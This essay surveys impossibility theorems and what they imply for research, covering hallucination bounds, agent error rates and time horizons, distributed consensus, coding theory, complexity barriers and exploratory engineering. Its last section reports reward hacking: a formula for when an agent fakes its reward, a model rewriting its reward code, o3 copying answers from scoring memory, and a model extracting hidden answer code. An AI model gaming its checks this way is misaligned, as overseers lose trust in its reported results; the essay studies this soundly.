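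Turing used the same method to build a program that defeats a given halting checker. Whether that program halts is a matter of fact, but *f* is "true" only because Xu and colleagues chose it to disagree with the models. Nothing suggests that the capitals of countries or the side effects of medicines follow such a function. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless infers that hallucination is inevitable for any learning system in open-ended domains. The theorem shows only that for every list of models there is some possible truth they would get wrong, not that they get the facts of the actual world wrong.

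A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong. For example, a model that is wrong about exactly one string of bits of each length makes infinitely many errors, but on random 20-bit strings it is wrong less than once in a million. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) strengthen the theorem of Xu and colleagues by finding a single standard of acceptable answers that every language model fails to meet fully. They also show that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes.

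*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, uses a statistical argument to derive a lower bound on the rate of false statements, at a level people might observe in practice. The argument uses a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good applied in wartime codebreaking. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a training text appear exactly once, the formula gives about a 20 percent chance that the next birthday drawn from the same source is absent from the text. A model that matches the statistics of the text will produce unseen birthdays about that often, without any information about the correct dates.

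According to *Innovation* (2026), the bound assumes that true statements are rare among the plausible ones, and that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. Birthdays fit both conditions well, but the capital of a country fits them badly because a text usually mentions it many times. The bound also assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur.

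Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and they point out that a model which always answers "I don't know" never produces one. Their bound allows for this. They divide plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. They test the classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. If it mislabels a share *m* of them, the model's own error rate is at least

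2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where *δ* is the difference between the probability that the model gives to everything labelled valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

A model that has learned nothing about anyone's birthday might give every date the same probability. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364. Every statement falls just below the cutoff, so the classifier labels them all errors and is wrong about half the mixture. It labels nothing valid, so *δ* is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, almost exactly the model's true error rate of 364 in 365.

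If the model always says "I don't know", the classifier still gets half the mixture wrong. But the model puts all its probability on a sentence that hardly occurs in the training text, so *δ* is about 1 and the bound falls to zero. The theorem no longer implies that the model makes errors, because the model no longer imitates its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can teach the model to decline to answer in later training.

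They argue that models still guess because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 percent sure. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. On a test of obscure facts, o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions and got 75 percent wrong. A version of GPT-5 declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, while the share of right answers fell only from 24 to 22 percent.

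*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each using its knowledge to influence the answer. It defines hallucination as added confidence that none of the parts supplied, so a hallucinated answer may still be true. Karpowicz proves that when the parts contest the same facts, the network cannot at once report their knowledge truthfully, avoid hallucination, keep every relevant part involved and give the best answer. He states that his theorems do not show that every model or every query must fail.

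Karpowicz's own example makes the result look less alarming than the title suggests. Someone asks how negotiations between two countries ended, and the model has information about what one side wanted but not about the outcome. It could give the facts it has and state that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz counts this reply as a compromise because the user may find it unsatisfying, but most people who worry about hallucination would be content with it.

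| Work | What counts as a hallucination | Is "I don't know" one? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any answer that differs from a chosen truth function | Yes, unless the function gives that answer |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Any answer outside a chosen set of acceptable ones | Only if the set leaves it out |
| Kalai and colleagues | A plausible falsehood | No |
| Karpowicz | More confidence than the model's parts supplied, whether or not the answer is true | No, but it may waste knowledge |

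A developer can therefore accept all four sets of theorems and still try to build a medical assistant that never invents a dose. None of the theorems rules out an assistant that declines to answer when it is unsure, though it will be less useful the more often it declines.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks from 2023 that models which write one token at a time were doomed. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

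(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of error, a sequence of 1,000 steps has a 0.004 percent chance of being entirely correct. LeCun concluded that fixing this problem would require a major redesign.

The formula treats every error as fatal. If the model catches and repairs 95 percent of its errors, only 0.05 percent of steps do lasting damage, and 1,000 steps succeed about 61 percent of the time. Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong. If each of the roughly ten errors in 1,000 steps takes ten more steps to repair, the success rate falls only to about 58 percent.

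The formula also assumes that *e* stays the same throughout the task. If the chance of a fatal error were 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, even an endless task would succeed half the time. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on how errors occur, which experiments can test.

METR, a nonprofit research group, has the best-known measurements. It times skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and then fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the time people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) partly supported LeCun, since it found that agents often had more trouble stringing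 actions together than carrying out single steps.

But the horizon has grown quickly. METR (2026) estimated in January that it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If failures came at a constant rate per minute of human work, that rate would have fallen from 18 percent for GPT-4 to about 0.07 percent for Mythos. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models being more reliable, which lowers *e*, and better at adapting to mistakes, which lets them make repairs.

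The failures also don't look like independent slips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every run were like a coin toss, only one task in 64 would show six successes. Whether GPT-5 succeeds therefore depends much more on the particular task than on how many chances it has to slip.

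Data from daily work show the same thing, but with much lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, he finds that the corresponding length is about nine minutes.

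Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work, and he reports a gap of more than thirtyfold. The figures are also evidence against a constant error rate, under which 80 percent success at 16 minutes would mean about 8 percent at three hours, far below the 46 percent that OpenAI estimates. The mix of tasks is a likelier explanation for much of the failure. By OpenAI's count, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run its models.

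METR's figures for the newest models are much less certain. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos shows little more than that the model reached the top of the scale. Revising the tasks had already raised GPT-5's figure from 137 minutes to 214, and in March 2026 METR corrected another error that had inflated some recent values. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

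METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on tasks that a computer can check. But when models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is consistent with how agents correct mistakes. An agent can fix a mistake only if something reveals it, and a failed test reveals a bug more reliably than anything reveals a poor research idea.

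The agents in these studies still write one token at a time, so they belong to the class that LeCun called doomed. He could reply that tests and compilers supply the corrections from outside the model, and that adding them is part of the redesign he asked for. But his formula gave no reason to expect that adding them would be enough.

### Limits that did carry over

Some limits proved for one kind of model also apply to its successors. State-space models, such as Mamba, process text by updating a running summary, and their designers hoped this would make them better than transformers at keeping track of a changing situation. In 2024 Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved that the common versions of these models are also confined to TC⁰ in a single pass. Like transformers, they perform a fixed number of shallow operations, so they face the same obstacle with the shell game.

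The bound on birthdays applies to more kinds of model. Kalai and colleagues do not assume a transformer or even next-word prediction, and they say that their analysis also covers models that reason or search. They contrast the birthday errors with errors that a better model can remove. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but its successor R1 could count them correctly by spelling out the word. Better reasoning will not reveal the birthday of someone whom the training text never mentions, though a web search may supply it.

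Parity, the task that perceptrons could not compute, also limits how modern networks can be trained. Suppose that 50 inputs include a hidden subset, one of about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, and the label is 1 when an odd number of the inputs in that subset are on. Labels from any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. A guess that is wrong about even one input therefore predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy gives no hint of which subset to try next. In 1993 Michael Kearns proved that a learner which relies on approximate averages over the examples needs exponentially many of those averages to find the subset.

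Networks normally learn by following such averages, so adding layers or replacing the architecture does not help, but changing the method or the data does. Gaussian elimination, an old algebraic method, treats each example as an equation and can usually find the subset from fewer than 60 examples if the labels contain no errors. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that a network can learn the task efficiently if the training examples also show the parity after each successive input in the subset.

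## How these results should direct research

A theorem like the one about hidden parity can help people who still want to reach the goal by showing them what to stop trying. How much it should change their plans depends on what else they believe, and a small calculation shows how.

### Two routes to one goal

Suppose a laboratory is considering two routes to a goal, A and B. It estimates a 20 percent chance that only A works, a 10 percent chance that only B works and a 70 percent chance that neither does. A proof that A is impossible rules out 20 of every 100 equally likely cases, and B works in 10 of the 80 that remain. B's chance of working therefore rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, but the chance of reaching the goal falls from 30 to 12.5 percent.

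Suppose also that the goal is worth $100 million and that trying either route costs $10 million. Before the proof, the laboratory would try A first and turn to B only if A failed. It would expect to spend $18 million, with $10 million going to A and $8 million to B, since there is an 80 percent chance that it would need B. After the proof, it spends $10 million, all on B. The proof therefore lowers total expected spending but raises expected spending on B by $2 million. If B cost more than $12.5 million, the laboratory should give up the goal.

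B's chance rises only because the example assumes that at most one route works. If the two routes are independent, ruling out A does not change B's chance. The routes may also tend to succeed or fail together. If both work in 15 cases out of 100, only A in 5, only B in 5 and neither in 75, ruling out A lowers B's chance from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Readers of *Perceptrons* who gave up on networks with more layers were in effect assuming this kind of link.

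A proof can also be correct without applying to route A as an engineer would build it. If *s* is the probability that the theorem applies to A, the chance that A works is 20(1 − *s*) percent, and the chance that B works is 12.5*s* + 10(1 − *s*) percent.

| Probability that the theorem covers A | A works | B works | Either works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
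| 50% | 10% | 11.25% | 21.25% |
| 20% | 16% | 10.5% | 26.5% |

A remains the better choice until *s* reaches about 44 percent. At 80 percent, trying A is no longer worth $10 million, but it may be worth paying someone to find out whether the theorem covers A. If it does, the laboratory tries B and expects a net gain of $2.5 million. If it doesn't, the laboratory can return to the original plan, with an expected gain of $12 million. The weighted average is $4.4 million, compared with $2 million for trying B without checking, so the laboratory should pay up to $2.4 million for the answer.

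### Agreement between computers

Researchers in distributed computing have examined one theorem's assumptions in this way for forty years. Their problem is to make several computers agree on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to record a bank transfer, even if one of them crashes. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic method can guarantee this on an asynchronous network, where every message arrives but may take any length of time. The computers have no synchronized clocks and cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) reports that the theorem settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

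Call a state of the system open if it can still lead to either decision, and settled if it can lead to only one. The proof has three steps:

1. Some starting state is open. Suppose every starting state were settled. Take a start that leads to 0 and change the computers' initial votes one at a time until it becomes a start that leads to 1. At some point, changing a single computer's vote changes the result. But that computer might crash before sending anything. The others would then have to decide without knowing its vote, so they would decide the same way in both cases.
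2. From any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message and still leave the state open, if it first delays or reorders other messages suitably. Otherwise there would be a state in which one computer, P, settles the result alone, as 0 or 1, depending on the order of its own next steps. If P falls silent at that moment, the others have to decide without it. But P may only be slow, and its next steps could still commit it to the opposite decision.
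3. The network repeats step 2 for ever, giving each computer its turn and delivering its oldest waiting message. Every message arrives, every computer keeps working, and none of them ever decides.

No computer crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow it, because the computers cannot simply wait for a slow one that may have crashed.

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not rule out practical solutions, and that researchers needed more realistic assumptions about timing or less strict requirements. Three changes have worked:

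- **Randomness.** In a method that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, the computers toss coins when their votes are split. Five coins all match once in 16 tosses on average, so the chance of 100 tosses without a match is about 0.2 percent. The computers never make conflicting decisions, and with probability 1 they eventually decide.
- **Timing.** Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer designed methods that never produce conflicting decisions, however late the messages are. They guarantee a decision only if delays stay within some limit.
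- **Failure detectors.** In the 1990s Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg gave each computer a list of machines suspected of having crashed. The list may contain mistakes. If most of the machines keep working, agreement requires only that the lists eventually include every crashed machine and permanently clear at least one working one.

Raft, a method from 2014 that many cloud systems use, relies on both timing and randomness. Each server following the leader waits for a random time, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, and starts an election if it receives no message from the leader. If the network is slow enough, the servers may never elect a leader, but they still don't record conflicting decisions.

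In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) found that all the proofs she had collected depend on the limits of local knowledge. A computer that receives the same information in two situations must do the same thing in both. Such proofs can tell people when to stop looking for an algorithm, but Lynch doubted that most developers do stop, because their goals are flexible and they may settle for a system that works with high enough probability. When one group learned that their system could not possibly guarantee what they had believed it did, they corrected the claim and continued the project.

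Lynch and her colleagues had first guessed that a solution existed. They alternated between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that no algorithm could work, and the theorem came out of a counterexample to one of their algorithms. In an earlier project, she had tried to prove that *n* computers need about *n* values of shared memory to take fair turns using a resource. The reasons the proof kept failing led her group to a method that needs only about *n*/2. Her intuition about whether a problem had a solution was wrong about half the time, which is a good reason to fund work on both algorithms and impossibility proofs.

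### Codes for a noisy channel

In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proved that there is a ceiling on the rate of reliable communication over a noisy channel, and that engineers could get as close to it as they liked. Suppose a channel randomly flips 11 percent of the bits sent through it. If the sender repeats each bit and the receiver takes a majority vote, three copies reduce the error rate to 3.4 percent and five copies to 1.1 percent. Getting below one error in a million requires 25 copies, so the message takes 25 times as long to send. From this it seemed natural to conclude that near-perfect accuracy required a transmission rate close to zero.

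Shannon proved that this is wrong. If the channel flips each bit with probability *p*, it has a capacity of

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

message bits for each bit sent. For *p* = 0.11 this is 0.50. At any rate below *C*, some code makes errors as rare as the sender wants. At any rate above *C*, no code does.

Both halves of the proof depend on counting. When the sender transmits *n* bits, the noise almost always follows one of about 2^(*n*(1 − *C*)) patterns, so each codeword needs about that many received strings to itself. There are 2^*n* possible strings, so only about 2^(*nC*) codewords fit without much overlap, which gives the ceiling. To show that good codes exist, Shannon chose the codewords at random. With 2^(*nR*) codewords, the chance that the receiver mistakes the correct one for another is roughly 2^(−*n*(*C* − *R*)), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows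 if *R* is less than *C*. This is an average over all random codes, and at least one code must be as good as the average.

The proof does not identify such a code, and a random one would be impractical to decode. With 10,000 bits in a block and a rate of 0.49, a receiver would have to compare each block with 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ codewords. In the 1980s, the standard codes for space probes still needed nearly twice the minimum power. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders repeatedly exchange their estimates of each bit. The codes came within 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, needing about 17 percent more power than the minimum.

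In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues reduced the excess to about 1 percent in simulations with very long blocks. They used a type of code that Robert Gallager had invented around 1960. Most engineers had neglected it, partly because the computers of the time could not handle it. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, which provably reach capacity on a large class of channels and are fast to decode.

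Engineers in the 1980s knew from Shannon's existence proof that better codes could still save almost half the power. Without that proof, they could reasonably have thought their codes were close to the best possible. By 2001, codes for long blocks were so close to Shannon's limit, which no code can beat, that hardly any power was left to save. Further work therefore had to aim at something else, such as speed or short messages.

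The maximum rate is lower for short messages, and in 2010 Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú published accurate estimates of it. By their formula, if a 500-bit block may fail one time in a thousand, the best rate on the 11 percent channel is about 0.38. An engineer who judged a code of that length against Shannon's limit of 0.50 would waste time looking for an impossible improvement.

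### Theorems about proofs

Complexity theorists have proved theorems that rule out some of their own methods. Their main open question is whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, equals NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. Suppose there is at most one password of each length, and the oracle answers only whether a given string is a password. A program can check a 100-bit password with one question, but may need 2¹⁰⁰ questions to find out whether one exists. P ≠ NP for programs with a suitable oracle of this kind, but P = NP for programs with a different oracle that is powerful enough to make solving as easy as checking.

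Many proofs, including Turing's proof about halting, relativize, meaning that they work equally well whatever oracle the programs may consult. No relativizing proof can settle whether P = NP, because a proof that P ≠ NP would also apply to the second oracle, where P = NP, and a proof that P = NP would also apply to the first, where P ≠ NP. Lipton and Regan (2013), in *No-Go Theorems*, explain that a successful proof has to examine how computers compute rather than treat them as black boxes. A referee can therefore reject a relativizing proof of either claim without finding the faulty line, much as the Patent Office rejects perpetual motion machines.

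Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in 1994. Many proofs that a function needs a large circuit depend on a property that no function with a small circuit has. They called such a proof natural if many random functions have the property and a computer can test for it efficiently. Such a test would distinguish random functions from those with small circuits. But modern cryptography depends on functions with small circuits that nobody can efficiently tell from random ones. If that cryptography is secure, no natural proof can show that P ≠ NP.

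Neither barrier is evidence that P = NP. In the two-route calculation, the goal is a proof and route A is a family of techniques. Losing route A makes an early proof less likely but does not affect whether P equals NP. The barriers have also not stopped all progress. The proof of a 1990 theorem about interactive proofs used algebra in a way that does not relativize. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that such algebraic methods face a wider barrier, called algebrization. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a new limit on what a class of circuits can compute, using an argument that appears to avoid all three barriers.

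Lipton and Regan also discuss how easily people can overestimate a barrier. Computers can solve linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities, in time polynomial in their size. Theorists have proved that no linear program of polynomial size can describe all the routes of a travelling salesman in the standard way. But a computer can sometimes solve an exponentially large linear program quickly, if it has a fast way to find an inequality that a wrong answer violates. A set of small programs that together cover the problem might also work. Lipton and Regan therefore think the theorem may be a reason to proceed carefully with this approach rather than abandon it.

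### What a design can add

Drexler writes in *Nanosystems* that exploratory engineering "can expose otherwise unexpected rewards from pursuing particular research directions" (quoted in Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014, *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that physics permits a machine and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that someone can find a way to build it. The overall chance of success is then 10 percent. A convincing design raises the first figure to nearly 100 percent, which doubles the overall chance to about 20 percent. A second design for the same machine adds little, because the remaining doubt is whether anyone can build it starting from current technology. That is a good reason to give exploratory design only a small share of the research budget. A few people with computers can produce the first convincing design, and most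 of the money should then go to experiments on the steps between current technology and the machine.

Quantum computing offers a clear example of exploratory engineering directing research successfully. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, if anyone could build one, would quickly factor the big numbers that protect much of the internet's traffic. The American standards agency NIST called for replacement codes in 2016 and published the first standards for them in 2024. No existing quantum computer could break the old codes, but replacing them takes years, so it made sense to begin early.

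Muehlhauser and Hibbard also credit exploratory engineering with prompting large investments in nanoscale technology and the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but this is much less clear. A correspondent quoted by The New Atlantis calls the story that Drexler's vision led to the initiative "hugely misleading at almost every point". In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler recalls that many researchers were already studying thin films, small particles and large molecules, and that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. The term "nanotechnology" seems to have directed more money than Drexler's designs did, and much of that money went to work already under way.

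### Agents that cheat on their rewards

Muehlhauser and Hibbard extend exploratory engineering to AI safety. They propose to predict the behaviour of whole classes of future AI systems from their mathematical structure, because engineers can test or verify only systems that already exist. Their main model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. It gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so that simpler explanations count for more, and discards programs that contradict its observations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

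Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents of this kind a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They considered four agents with different aims:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing the goal achieved, preferably soon | Fakes the observations that count as success |
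| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its surroundings | Avoids constant use, because faked data tell it nothing new |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent takes a few lines. Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of the box, and let *r* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it can earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *P*. Ignoring it gives at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

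*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent starts cheating once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent has to be 91 percent sure before it cheats. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and do not claim full proofs.

In a related argument from the same year, Daniel Dewey claimed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace those people with a more reliable source. He proposed agents that instead learn what people value from whatever their designers define as evidence of those values.

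Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggested a different remedy, in which the agent learns a model of the world and then calculates utility from the model's state. A cleaning robot that maximises how clean the room looks can do well by covering its camera. If it instead maximises how clean the room is in its model, it gains nothing by doing so, because the model predicts that the room will stay dirty. Hibbard supported this with two examples but did not prove it for a broad class of agents. His method also needs a description of "room" and "dirt" that matches something in the model the agent learns. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, showed that utility functions based on states do not guarantee safety, since some of them directly favour self-delusion.

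None of these agents is a design in Drexler's sense. No computer can run AIXI, because weighing every program would require solving the halting problem. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accept this and restrict exploratory engineering to finite versions of AIXI, one of which has learned to play Pac-Man. But nobody has a finite version that could run a company or even clean a house, so the models do not show that anyone can build a capable agent. The results about these models are more like no-go theorems. They imply that no agent will keep working honestly if it maximises the reward it observes and is sure enough that it can easily fake that reward.

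Today's AI systems may fall outside that scope. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward adjusts a network during training, and that the trained network need not pursue reward. If he is right, a network could learn to do its job well and not change its score even when it had the opportunity.

Experiments have since produced some of the predicted behaviour. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using rewards based on human judgments of short videos. The hand instead learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on tasks where it could earn rewards by flattery and other easy forms of cheating. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, and it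 rewrote the code to increase that reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials.

METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case it found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it as its own. On another set of tasks it cheated in less than 1 percent of attempts. METR suggested that the model might have cheated more on the first set because it could see the scoring code. That fits Ring and Orseau's formula, in which an agent cheats once it is confident that it can, but the tasks also differed in other ways, including difficulty.

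The evidence does not show that these systems maximise reward in the way AIXI would. Anthropic's model could see the code but left it unchanged more than 99 percent of the time, whereas a true maximiser that understood the opportunity would have changed it almost every time. The results could also come from habits that training happened to reward. A laboratory could compare the two explanations by giving a model an obvious way to set its own score and varying how much reward it can get from honest work. The formula implies that the more reward honest work brings, the surer a reward-maximiser must be of the opportunity before taking it. A simple habit of cheating gives no reason to expect that pattern.
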